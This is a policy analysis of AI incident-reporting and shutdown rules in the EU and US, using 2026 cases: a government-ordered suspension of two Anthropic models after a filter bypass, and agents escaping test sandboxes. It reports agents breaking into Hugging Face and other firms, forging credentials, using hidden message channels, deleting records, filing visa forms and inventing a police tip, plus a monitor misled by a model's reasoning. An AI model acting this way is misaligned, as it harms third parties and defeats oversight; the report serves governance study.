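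That April deadline depends on the hospital's backups. The draft guidance lists patient data that cannot be reliably restored as an example of irreversible disruption. If the hospital has a good copy, the same attack causes reversible disruption and the two-day limit doesn't apply. On the second day, it may still be unclear whether the data can be restored. Under the draft, providers of high-risk systems should send an initial report in that situation, and a model developer would be wise to do the same.

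The developer could also dispute the causal link, arguing that the theft made no difference because the attackers might have written similar ransomware with another model. But the draft's test concerns the harm "in its concrete form", and this particular ransomware came from the stolen model. The developer might add that theft is not a foreseeable use of its product, but that argument would be weak because, under Recital 115 of the Act, developers should guard against model theft.

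Under New York's law, the developer would not have to report the theft until it learned of the death, and its report would be due on 30 April. Under the Code, the report of the theft would be due more than seven weeks earlier. New York's deadline for reporting the death, however, is a week shorter than the Code's.

### What EU law requires on stopping

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the person overseeing them can stop them in a safe state, using a stop button or a similar procedure. The safe-state requirement addresses the harm that a system controlling a machine or a treatment may do if it shuts off abruptly, a problem that SB 1047 left mostly to the developer's judgment.

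This stop function works on one system at one site. A hospital could use it to halt a faulty triage tool, but the underlying model would keep running for everyone else. Article 55 does not expressly require the developer of a general-purpose model to be able to shut that model down.

Under Article 93, the Commission may request that a developer restrict a general-purpose model's availability on the market, or withdraw or recall the model. Before making a request, it may hold a "structured dialogue" in which the developer can offer commitments. Although the Act calls this a request, the Commission can fine a developer that does not comply up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

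The power resembles the American idea of a shutdown order, but it covers only the EU market. A developer could withdraw a model from European customers and still serve it elsewhere or use it internally. Article 93 sets no deadline for compliance, and a recall would not remove copies already downloaded.

The AI Office can act against products as well as models. The European Union's July amendments gave it the powers of a market surveillance authority over most AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, including the power to withdraw or recall a system that breaks the rules. It must tell the national authority first. To enforce corrective action, it can impose a penalty for each day of delay, apparently up to 5 percent of average daily turnover. For a company with €36.5 billion in annual turnover, the maximum would be €5 million a day, a quarter of the figure in the Kill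 Switch Act, ignoring the exchange rate.

### What applies in December 2026

| Provision | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Article 55 duty to report incidents | In force since 2 August 2025; models already on the market then have until 2 August 2027 |
| Commission's powers to fine developers and to restrict, withdraw or recall models | In force since 2 August 2026 |
| Code of Practice deadlines | In use, but voluntary |
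| Article 73 duty to report incidents | Formally in force since 2 August 2026, but probably of little effect yet |
| Article 14 stop function | Postponed to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for safety components of regulated products |

The general-purpose track is therefore the one that matters now. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines since August, according to its *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. It also gained the power to recall models then, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). OpenAI notified EU authorities in 2026 in connection with that summer's AI-agent break-ins.

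The Code's deadlines have less legal force than New York's 72-hour deadline. The July amendments describe codes of practice as having "limited legal effect", and following one does not create a legal presumption of compliance. But developers may rely on an approved code to demonstrate compliance. In *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice*, the European Commission promises to focus its enforcement on whether signatories follow the Code. A developer that has not signed must still report without undue delay, and it would have trouble defending a report made long after the Code's deadline.

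The July amendments postponed three sections of the Act on high-risk systems, but Article 73, which covers incident reporting, is not in any of them. However, one of the postponed sections contains the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, so until those rules apply, it is hard to see which provider would have to report. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the December 2027 and August 2028 dates for the high-risk rules without treating incident reports separately. Even after those dates, systems already on the market will mostly be exempt until their design changes significantly.

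### Scaled deadlines or one fixed window

The argument for scaling the deadlines is that early notice is more useful in some cases than in others. If an AI system has caused a power station to fail, the authorities may be able to protect the next one, so even two days is a long time. If a recruitment tool has discriminated against applicants, the provider may need weeks of statistics to establish it, and a report on the third day would contain very little. Scaling also means that the many small providers of high-risk systems don't have to treat every incident as an emergency.

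The EU's tiers are based more on urgency than on severity, which explains why a death has a longer deadline than a theft of model weights. The EU's medical device rules use the same deadlines of two, ten and 15 days, with the shortest for a serious threat to public health. This works for devices, because a single death may take time to explain while a contaminated batch needs immediate action. It suits AI models less well, because every copy of a model may share the fault that led to the first death.

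A fixed window lets a company know its deadline before it has classified the harm. In the hospital case, the developer had to find out about another organisation's backups to learn whether it had two days or five. Under staged deadlines, a company that is unsure also has a reason to choose the milder category, and an official would struggle to prove that the choice was dishonest. The harm may also change, since a theft that looks minor in March can contribute to a death in April.

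Under a fixed 72-hour window, the first report of a theft would be due two days sooner than under the Code, of a death seven days sooner, and of the lesser harms 12 days sooner. Reports of infrastructure failures would be due a day later. An emergency rule like the American states' 24-hour one could avoid that delay, provided it covers threats that have not yet hurt anyone.

A fixed deadline seems better for a frontier developer's first notice. There are few of these companies, they have staff who can send a short form at any hour, and the Code already lets them submit it incomplete. Scaling deadlines to severity makes more sense for later reports, since a serious incident calls for updates more often than every four weeks. The EU's tiers are easier to justify for high-risk systems, which have many more providers and whose harms are mostly local.

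## Two Anthropic models are switched off worldwide, June 2026

On Friday 12 June 2026, the US government barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both off for every customer that evening. The order relied on export-control law, not on any of the AI laws described so far. The episode is still useful evidence about shutdown, because outsiders recorded some of the times when a widely used model went offline.

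Mythos 5 and Fable 5 run on the same underlying model. Mythos 5 is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting flaws in software, so Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations, mostly for defending their systems. Fable 5, the public version, had filters that passed requests about hacking to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

Anthropic released both models on 9 June. Within two days, researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and sells access to its models, had found a way around some of Fable 5's filters. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the Treasury Secretary about the workaround on 11 June, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026).

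### How long the halt took

| Eastern time, 12 June | Event | Time since the letter |
|---|---|---|
| About 1:00 pm | The government phones Anthropic and gives it 90 minutes to take both models down | |
| 5:21 pm | Anthropic receives the written order | 0 |
| 8:50 pm | Anthropic's status page announces the suspension | 3 hours 29 minutes |
| 9:26 pm | AWS, Amazon's cloud division, posts that Anthropic has asked it to revoke access | 4 hours 5 minutes |
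| About 10:00 pm | Users have lost access to Fable 5 | About 4 hours 40 minutes |

The first and last times come from Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), which attributes the account of the phone call to a source at Anthropic. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) gives the time of the letter. IsDown, a site that tracks outages, has copies of the two notices, *We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026) and *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026). The second copy does not give a time zone, so 9:26 pm is based on the assumption that it uses UTC like the first.

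The halt therefore took a little under five hours from the written order, or about nine from the phone call. The technical work may have taken much less time. Anthropic has not published when it decided to comply or when its engineers began, so it could have spent most of the five hours reading the letter and arguing with officials.

The shutdown also took place under easy conditions. The models were three days old, so few customers could have depended on them, and an older model could take over much of the work. The company obeyed, and neither the models nor an attacker tried to prevent the shutdown. Five hours is a reasonable guide to how quickly a willing developer can shut down a hosted model, but it is little help in estimating how long it would take to stop a model that has spread to systems the developer doesn't control.

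### Why everyone lost access

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to get a licence before providing either model to any destination abroad or to any "foreign person", according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). US export rules can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export to that person's home country. The licence requirement therefore covered foreign customers in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties.

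The order took effect at once, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality as requests came in. Blocking foreign internet addresses would have missed a French engineer working in Chicago and cut off an American on holiday in Paris.

Many requests also come from other companies' software, through an application programming interface (API). The developer then knows which company is paying but usually not who typed the question. National Law Review warned companies that their foreign staff might reach the models indirectly, through internal tools or automated agents.

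Anthropic could, however, cut off a single organisation. Some weeks earlier, the government had asked it to remove a global telecommunications company's access to Mythos, and Anthropic did so quickly, according to a source close to the company whom Herrera and Nolan quote. Developers can block accounts and organisations because they keep records of them. If an order distinguishes users by something the developer doesn't record, such as citizenship, the only safe way to comply may be to switch off the model for everyone.

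### Deciding, and refusing new requests

Anthropic's decision to carry out the halt seems to have been the slowest part of the process. Officials spent about 24 hours trying to persuade the company to take the model down voluntarily, according to NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act*, which relays reporting by Politico. Anthropic withdrew it only after the written order arrived. The public record doesn't show who at the company made the decision, or whether they followed a procedure written in advance.

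The next step is to refuse new requests, which the developer can do by setting its servers to return an error to any request for that model. Anthropic's notice listed its chat service, its API and two agent products, Claude Code and Claude Cowork. There is no public log of when each began refusing requests or whether some regions lost access before others.

### Running agents and access keys

Refusing requests also stops most agents, because an agent chooses its next action by sending the model another request. But an answer already in progress may finish unless the developer cuts it off, and any program the agent has started on a customer's computer may keep running.

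This matters for models that can work alone for a long time. Anthropic advertised Fable 5 with an example from the payments company Stripe, where the model rewrote parts of a 50-million-line codebase in a day. An agent that lost its model halfway through such a job would leave a mixture of old and new code, and engineers would have to finish the changes or undo them. It is unclear what happened to jobs running on 12 June, or whether Anthropic allowed time to save the work.

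Access keys are codes a customer's software sends to prove it may use the service. A developer might revoke a key if someone stole it or an agent was misusing it. Revoking customers' keys in this case would also have cut them off from Anthropic's other models, so the sensible course was to leave the keys valid but end their access to the two models. No public account mentions revoked keys, and the case did not test how fast Anthropic could cancel them. Agents may also hold passwords to a customer's own systems, and only the customer can cancel those passwords.

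### Cloud partners and staff

Anthropic had to ask its cloud partners to switch off the models. AWS posted its notice 36 minutes after Anthropic's announcement, and the notice confirms that the request covered all users in all regions. The request fits the earlier inference that a developer needs Amazon's help to withdraw a model from Bedrock. Amazon had reported the weakness, so it had little reason to delay.

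Fable 5 was also available through Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry, and through products that resell access. GitHub (2026) suspended the model that day across Copilot, its coding assistant. There are no comparable times for Google and Microsoft, and none of the companies has said whether a contract required it to act by a deadline.

SB 1047's "full shutdown" would have covered a developer's internal use and further training, and it is unclear whether Anthropic's suspension would have met that definition. The order barred Anthropic's foreign employees from using the models, but not its American employees. Many of its foreign-born staff needed the models for their work, Axios reported. Anthropic announced that it was removing access "for all users", but did not explain whether that included its American researchers.

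### Moving customers to an older model

Opus 4.8, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 remained available. Opus 4.8 was the closest substitute, at half the price, and some Fable 5 requests already went to it when a filter triggered. There is no public evidence that Anthropic extended this arrangement to every request. Developers had to choose another model themselves.

Moving customers to an older model can overload it. IsDown's history of Anthropic's status page lists elevated errors on Opus 4.8 from 10:03 pm Eastern, soon after Fable 5 was switched off. A rush of displaced users could explain the errors, but IsDown gives no cause and lists similar errors on several other days that week, so the timing could be a coincidence.

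### Preserving the evidence and confirming the halt

A developer can switch a model off without deleting it. Zheng (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 access restored on AI Gateway*, told customers of the web company Vercel that the Fable 5 model restored in July was the same one with updated filters, so Anthropic must have kept its weights.

When it launched the models, Anthropic began keeping all requests and answers, including those sent through partner clouds, for 30 days. It said it would then delete them in almost all cases. Records from 9 June would have reached that limit on 9 July, eight days after Fable 5 returned. If the dispute had lasted a month, investigators could have lost the first records unless Anthropic made an exception. Anthropic has not announced whether it made one.

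Finally, someone has to check that the model is off. *Claude Fable 5 Status*, an outside service run by thinkBOLD, sent test requests every five minutes to Anthropic's API and to OpenRouter, which routes requests to many models, and showed Fable 5 offline. These results, GitHub's notice and users' loss of access are good evidence that the public service had stopped, but they can't show whether anyone was still running the model inside Anthropic. Neither Anthropic nor the government has published an audit of the halt.

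### What broke for customers

People who used Fable 5 in a chat window could pick another model from a menu. Companies whose software requested the model by name had more difficulty, because the software got an error until someone changed its settings.

Automatic retries could make this worse. Programs often wait and retry after a failed request, which works when a server is briefly overloaded. In *I Checked Why Claude Fable 5 Was Suspended 4 Days After Launch*, a developer who writes as tokenmixai describes a program that tries five times and doubles its wait after each failure. It would spend 31 seconds waiting and then fail anyway. A better program would recognise that the model had been withdrawn and immediately send the task to a substitute. The writer works for a company that sells this kind of switching, but the advice is sound.

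Using a substitute model can cause less visible problems. National Law Review advised companies to check that their contracts, data rules and testing procedures allowed a different model before rerouting work to it, and to record which model they used. If software switches models without notice, a company may charge a client for Fable 5 while delivering work done with Opus 4.8. Some software also refers to models by an alias, a general name that points to whichever version is current, so its owners may not have realised they were using a suspended model.

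The organisations using Mythos 5 had no public equivalent, since Anthropic had restricted the model because of its unusual hacking skills. The loss weakened the cyber capabilities of US allies, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Nolan (2026) reported in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* that, according to the British MP Al Carns, hospitals, companies and researchers had been using Fable 5. Neither account describes an injury or gives a figure for the losses. The models were only three days old, so serious harm from the withdrawal would have been surprising.

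### Nineteen days to return

Access came back in stages.

| Date | Who regained access |
|---|---|
| 26 June | Approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff, for Mythos 5 only |
| 30 June | Nobody yet, but the government lifts the export controls on both models |
| 1 July | Fable 5 users worldwide, on Anthropic's own services |

The first stage used a list of organisations, which avoided having to check each person's nationality. Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time. Info-Tech Research Group's *Big 5 AI Vendor Roundup* (2026) put the number of approved organisations at roughly 100, all in the United States, and access to Mythos 5 remained limited to them after the controls ended.

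Anthropic promised a return date for its own services but said only that AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry would follow "as quickly as possible". Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) confirmed that the model was available again on AWS on 1 July, after a short lag. GitHub announced the model's return to Copilot the same day. It is unclear when Google and Microsoft restored it.

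Pingoru's status tracker, *Is Anthropic down?*, records the suspension as a 19-day incident, the longest in a year when Anthropic's incidents typically lasted five hours. Almost all of that time went on reaching an agreement and improving the filters, since restoring the models took only about a day once the government allowed it. The letter of 12 June set no end date, so the two sides had to negotiate the conditions for a restart, a gap Perez found in AI governance instruments.

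Anthropic restored service with a newly trained filter that blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time. The filter also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging.

### An earlier withdrawal at OpenAI

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a faulty update more slowly and without a government order. It finished releasing a new version of GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on Friday 25 April, and soon found that the new version flattered users excessively. Late on Sunday, the company changed the instructions that the model received with every conversation, which reduced the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

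OpenAI said it took a day so that it could keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults. It was replacing one version with another while people continued to use ChatGPT, whereas Anthropic only had to stop serving two models. This probably explains much of the difference between OpenAI's 24 hours and Anthropic's five. Legislators who want a fast halt would therefore do better to set one deadline for stopping a dangerous model and a later one for providing a replacement, though customers would have to manage without the replacement in the meantime.

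The withdrawals of Tay and Galactica can't be compared in the same way, because O'Brien and colleagues report how long the companies left the models up, not how long it took to remove them.

### The government's ground and Anthropic's objection

Lutnick warned in his letter of an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use or obtain the models, according to Freifeld, who reported on a copy for Reuters. He apparently did not explain how the models created that risk. Bloomberg's report, carried by News Times, said he did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, in the Harvard Law Review, points out that the letter barred foreigners of every nationality, although the rule it cited concerns military intelligence in a few specified countries.

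In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that the decision was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. He said other departments had not reviewed the decision and did not need to, S&P Global (2026) reported.

Anthropic objected that the technique was narrow and had revealed a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could find without any trick. It argued that if one such weakness justified a recall, no developer could release a new model. Anthropic later found in tests that even Haiku 4.5, its least capable current model, could reproduce the single attack demonstration in Amazon's report.

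Anthropic had a lot of money at stake, so its own tests need outside support, and they have some. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and read the report at Anthropic's request, told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of proportion. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting the company's position. On the published evidence, Anthropic has the better case about this technique. But the government has not released its evaluation, and officials may have been more worried about what the next bypass would reveal.

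The two sides also disagree about who was unreasonable. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that he refused. A source at the company said the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes and no details of the threat. Both accounts could be accurate. Anthropic could not have produced a new filter in 90 minutes, but it could have paused the model temporarily, and a source familiar with the government's thinking said a pause would have avoided the order.

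Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe models through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Export law is an awkward substitute for such a statute. Its rules on deemed exports cover the "release" of technology, but Fable 5's users receive only answers, not the weights or code. *Harvard Law Review* says calling that a release is a considerable stretch. At least one company sued over the order on 23 June, and a later bill in Congress cites the episode.

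Anthropic complied with the order before disputing it. If it had asked a court that Friday evening to suspend the order and kept the models running in the meantime, they might have stayed online for days, however quickly its engineers could have switched them off.

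## The AI-agent break-ins of summer 2026 and what had to be reported

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that AI agents had broken into other organisations' computer systems during tests. California's reporting law had been in force since January, but state officials said OpenAI's case fell below the law's threshold.

### OpenAI's agents enter Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how well several models could hack. In the test, called ExploitGym, an agent must exploit a weakness in a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI had turned off the filters that stop customers from using its models for cyberattacks, so that it could see the models' full ability. It ran the agents in sandboxes, isolated computers without direct access to the internet.

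The agents got out and searched other companies' services for the test's answers. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a research model that the company never meant to release did most of this, though agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. Between 11 and 13 July, the agents broke into the systems that Hugging Face uses to serve its customers. They ran code on 41 of its machines, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report.

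Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, then announced it on 16 July without knowing whose model was responsible. OpenAI's own security alert came on 19 July, after the agents had moved on to OpenAI's internal networks. OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in on 20 July, told Hugging Face that day, and told the public on 21 July.

A week later, OpenAI (2026) added that the agents had used four accounts on four other services during the incident. An OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had been in contact with law enforcement and other authorities, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. OpenAI also notified EU authorities, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from GovAI, an AI governance research organisation.

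### Anthropic searches its own records

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to look for similar cases. On Thursday 23 July, Anthropic began reviewing 141,006 runs of its own hacking tests, and it stopped all such tests that day after seeing signs that some had reached the internet. By Friday it had found three cases in which a Claude model had entered a real organisation's systems. It notified the three organisations on Monday 27 July and published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on 30 July. The report does not mention notifying any authority.

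The earliest of the three cases dated from April. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed anything.

An outside contractor, Irregular, had built the exercises. The models were told that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open. One model took credentials from a real company with the same name as the exercise's fictional target and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. Another published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then used stolen credentials to enter a security company's systems. The third broke into a company's application but stopped once it identified the company as real.

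The July search had missed some records. In August, while gathering material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, Anthropic found a fourth case, from January 2026. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

In July, Anthropic described the three cases as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models' behavior. After a longer study, it concluded that the models had been reckless and had tended to interpret evidence in whatever way let them continue. In its later account, Anthropic also disclosed that the model that broke into the company with the shared name had deleted records there.

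### Visa forms and a false police tip

Anthropic next looked for milder cases, in which a model had used real websites in ways nobody intended, and published the results on 9 October. The cases included models submitting forms they should not have submitted and bypassing access limits, according to Ghaffary's Bloomberg report, *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*.

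The forms included 20 US visa applications, which a model submitted on the State Department's live website. They were incomplete, according to HuffPost Greece's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ*, and the department processed none of them. Accounts differ on the dates. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026) dates 19 of the applications to August 2025 and one to May 2026. HuffPost Greece and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) date the 19 to August 2026. If the August 2026 date is right, the model submitted most of the applications after Anthropic had begun its July review.

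In another test, on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 came across a web page where Philadelphia police asked for information about an unsolved murder. The model made up a sighting near the scene and submitted it. A spam filter caught the message before any detective saw it.

| | Hugging Face break-in | Anthropic's first three break-ins | Visa forms | False police tip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When it happened | 11 to 13 July | From April | May 2026, and August of 2025 or 2026 | 18 July |
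| Who noticed | Hugging Face | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| When the developer knew | 20 July | 24 July | Late September | 28 September |
| When it told the victim | 20 July | 27 July, except one it could not yet reach | 8 October | 7 October |
| Authorities it told | Law enforcement and EU authorities, on unstated dates | None mentioned | State Department, 8 October; White House, 9 October | Philadelphia police, 7 October; White House, 9 October |
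| When it told the public | 21 July | 30 July | 9 October | 9 October |

OpenAI went public a day after learning that its agents were responsible, so a 72-hour deadline starting then would not have made it any faster. Most of the delay in these cases came before the developer found out. Anthropic took 72 days to find the false police tip and another nine to tell the police.

### The Hugging Face case under each definition

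The same break-in gets different answers under the American and European definitions, and even under successive versions of the same bill.

| Definition | Reportable? | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | Probably | Whether the event "demonstrably" increased the risk of a critical harm |
| SB 53, California | No | No death or injury, and doubtful evidence of deception |
| RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 | Very probably | Whether the event gave demonstrable evidence of increased risk |
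| RAISE Act as amended in March 2026 | No | The same words as in SB 53 |
| EU AI Act, its own definition | Doubtful | Whether the harm to property was serious |
| EU Code of Practice | Yes, for a model the Act covers | "Cyberattacks" count as serious cybersecurity breaches |

SB 1047 would have covered a model acting autonomously other than at a user's request, and a critical failure of technical controls, and the Hugging Face break-in fits both descriptions. OpenAI had asked the agents to attack test software, not Hugging Face, and one agent's recorded reasoning during the break-in included the words "This is arguably unauthorized".

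The harder requirement is a demonstrable increase in the risk of a critical harm, such as mass casualties. The break-in probably meets it, because for several days the agents held working credentials to a company whose models and data many other developers use, which temporarily raised the risk. A lawyer for OpenAI could respond that the agents were focused on passing a test, that they went nowhere near a power grid, and that the break-in didn't make the model any more dangerous. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Wiener thinks Newsom should have signed SB 1047.

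The answer is clearer under SB 53. Two of its four kinds of incident require a death or bodily injury, and there is no sign that the break-in hurt anyone. A third requires a catastrophic risk to have materialised. The agents' conduct fits part of the definition of such a risk, since they carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, but the damage fell far short of the $1 billion threshold.

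The fourth kind requires deception of the developer that shows materially increased catastrophic risk, but it does not require injury. The agents subverted OpenAI's controls and at one point forged administrator credentials. It is debatable whether a forged credential deceives the developer or only its software.

The exclusion for safety evaluations, to which KQED partly attributes the gap, probably did not keep this case out. It covers only an evaluation designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour, and ExploitGym measures hacking. It also would not cover ordinary training, where OpenAI's agents had first got round their internet restrictions in May. An official who wanted a report would have had to show that the case met the terms "deceptive" and "materially increased", and California's officials concluded that it did not qualify.

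The test in New York's first version was more suitable than SB 1047's. An event had to give demonstrable evidence of increased risk, which a break-in can do without adding to the risk. In its August account, OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and evidence that capable agents can "take dangerous actions that no human directed". It would have been awkward for OpenAI to also claim that it had nothing to report.

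The amended New York act uses California's definition, so its 72-hour deadline would have made no difference. It was not yet in force anyway.

In Europe, the break-in does not clearly meet the AI Act's definition of a serious incident. Nobody died, no critical infrastructure failed, and copying someone's code may not count as serious harm to property. A leak of personal data might have breached EU rules that protect fundamental rights, but in July it was unclear whether the agents had taken any customer data. The Code of Practice expressly includes cyberattacks, so a developer that follows it would have to report the break-in. The first report would have been due by 25 July, five days after OpenAI learned that its models were involved.

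OpenAI's notice to EU authorities does not prove that it had a duty to send one, because a company may well voluntarily notify a regulator about something the press has already reported.

### Harm done and risk revealed

California's legislators based the definition mostly on damage. This makes it easy to apply, but what must be reported to the state then depends on luck. The agents attacked Hugging Face because they inferred that it might hold the answers to their test. If they had inferred the same about a hospital's server, the same behaviour might have injured someone and met the definition.

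Hugging Face suffered real harm, so the incident was a near miss only by comparison with the catastrophes that the laws describe. Other events of 2026 were near misses in the ordinary sense. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic discovered it had run those conversations without its filters against bioweapons misuse. The company judged the gap very unlikely to have raised real-world risk. But it also concluded that other, undiscovered gaps were now more likely, and it raised its assessment of the risk its models had posed in February from very low to low.

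A regulator would want to know about that even though it caused no harm, but SB 53 does not require a report. Under SB 1047, Anthropic could have argued that short conversations with contractors did not demonstrably increase any risk. To cover near misses, a definition probably has to depend on what an event shows about the developer's controls, as New York's first version nearly did.

### Tests, internal use and whose model it was

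All the break-ins described here happened during tests, so a general exclusion for testing would have exempted every one of them. The AI Kill Switch Act has such an exclusion. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, a company would have to report only events that occur outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". The bill's sponsors cited the Hugging Face break-in when they introduced it.

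There is a reasonable argument for treating tests differently, because developers remove safeguards during them and a model may do things that the released version would not. OpenAI said its production safeguards would have detected the agents' activity as unsafe, and Anthropic made a similar point about its own. Those safeguards are relevant to how dangerous a released product is, but they did not protect Hugging Face during the test. A better distinction might be between what a model does inside a test and what it does to someone outside it.

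Laws that apply to products can also miss a model that a company never sells. The EU's duties fall on companies that place models on the market, and the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in was an internal prototype. But GPT-5.6 Sol, whose agents copied some private test data from Hugging Face into a public dataset, was apparently already released, so whether the EU's duty applied could depend on how much of the break-in a regulator attributed to Sol. SB 53 avoids this problem because its definition of an incident does not require a release.

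It took time to establish which models were involved. Hugging Face said in its 16 July notice that it still did not know which model had attacked it, as Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, pointed out. Bloomberg reported in July that three OpenAI models were involved, while OpenAI named two in its August report. If the victim can't identify the model, it can't warn the developer, so a law that relies on the developer's report then depends entirely on the developer's own monitoring.

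### Many small events

The false police tip, which landed in a spam folder, was trivial, and the twenty visa applications were a nuisance, so neither would meet any of the definitions above. Later in October, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had bypassed a paid-access limit to reach public totals of registered voters in Georgia, as 24 Chasa's *Изкуствен интелект заобиколи защитата и достигна до данни за избирателите в САЩ* reported. Claude had not entered the registration system or accessed any individual voter's record.

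These events suggest that agents habitually try to get around obstacles, which is also how the break-ins began. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intentions, 25 of which involved both overreach and deception. No agent in these cases took effective steps to disable monitoring or erase its records.

A definition applied to one incident at a time can't capture a pattern like this. Requiring a separate report for every incident would produce many reports on minor matters such as spam filters. A periodic summary seems more suitable. Large developers in California already have to send the state summaries of their internal risk assessments, and these could include counts of minor incidents by type, with a few examples, although the law does not require it.

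### When did OpenAI know?

Different people at OpenAI had seen signs of trouble well before 20 July. The table shows when a report would have been due if the reporting period had started with each sign. These deadlines would apply only if the event was reportable, which it almost certainly wasn't under SB 53.

| Date | What people at OpenAI knew | Due after 72 hours | Due after 15 days |
|---|---|---|---|
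| About 26 May | One team saw an agent exchanging messages through an unauthorised channel, and others reaching the internet against the rules | 29 May | 10 June |
| 27 June | Security staff traced an alert to a hacking test and advised that stopping it was not required | 30 June | 12 July |
| 5 July | Security staff found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal service | 8 July | 20 July |
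| 20 July | The company linked its agents to the break-in at Hugging Face | 23 July | 4 August |

The length of the reporting window would have mattered here. A 72-hour report on the events of 5 July would have been due three days before the agents entered Hugging Face's production systems, and a 15-day report a week after they finished.

The official who received such a report could have done little, since none of the state laws gives the recipient power to stop a test. But someone at OpenAI would have had to write it, and might have asked what the agents had been doing with their access. According to OpenAI, the leaders handling the 5 July incident did not know that the agents had built an improvised message board, or did not grasp what it meant, although another team had seen signs of it in May. OpenAI shut down the compromised service, rebuilt it, and restarted the hacking tests on 7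 July, and the agents were back on the internet the next day. In its technical report, the company acknowledged that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

It is unclear when a company "knows" something that only one of its teams has seen. Under New York's wording, a lawyer could argue that the team that had the facts in May had no reason to see them as a safety incident, and that the security leaders, who would have seen their significance, did not have the facts. An AI regulator could reject that argument, as the Irish regulator did in Twitter's data-breach case. Rejecting it would give companies a reason to make sure news of incidents reaches the people responsible for reporting.

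A reporting duty triggered by discovery also depends on how well a company looks for incidents. Anthropic learned of its break-ins months late, and only because it went back through old records. When it tested a new monitor on those records, the monitor missed the case of the malicious software package because the model's written reasoning led it to treat the incident as a simulation. A developer with weak monitoring will discover fewer incidents and so have fewer to report, the same problem that SB 1047 had with poor testing.

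### GovAI's seven recommendations

In a brief GovAI published on 18 September, Zaheed Kara argues that current rules do not reliably ensure that companies report such incidents, that anyone independent investigates them, or that other developers learn from them. The public had heard about the recent cases from researchers, government evaluators, the companies and the victims. The right-hand column gives an example from 2026 for each recommendation.

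| Recommendation | A case that bears on it |
|---|---|
| Make near misses reportable | OpenAI's agents took control of an internal service days before they entered Hugging Face |
| Include incidents during training, evaluation and internal use | All the break-ins happened during tests |
| Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses | METR's investigations at OpenAI and Anthropic took place because the companies agreed to them |
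| Require more reliable ways of attributing an agent's actions | Hugging Face could not tell whose model had attacked it |
| Specify what data developers must preserve | In August, Anthropic could still examine a test run from January |
| Try out safe harbours, to encourage candid early reports | Anthropic's first explanation of its break-ins did not survive closer study |
| Require plans to fix failures, check that companies carry them out, and share the lessons across the industry | Anthropic searched its records only after OpenAI went public |

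The first two would have made the most difference to whether California heard about the Hugging Face break-in, but only together. A rule that covered tests but still required an injury would not have applied to the break-in, and neither would a near-miss rule that left out tests.

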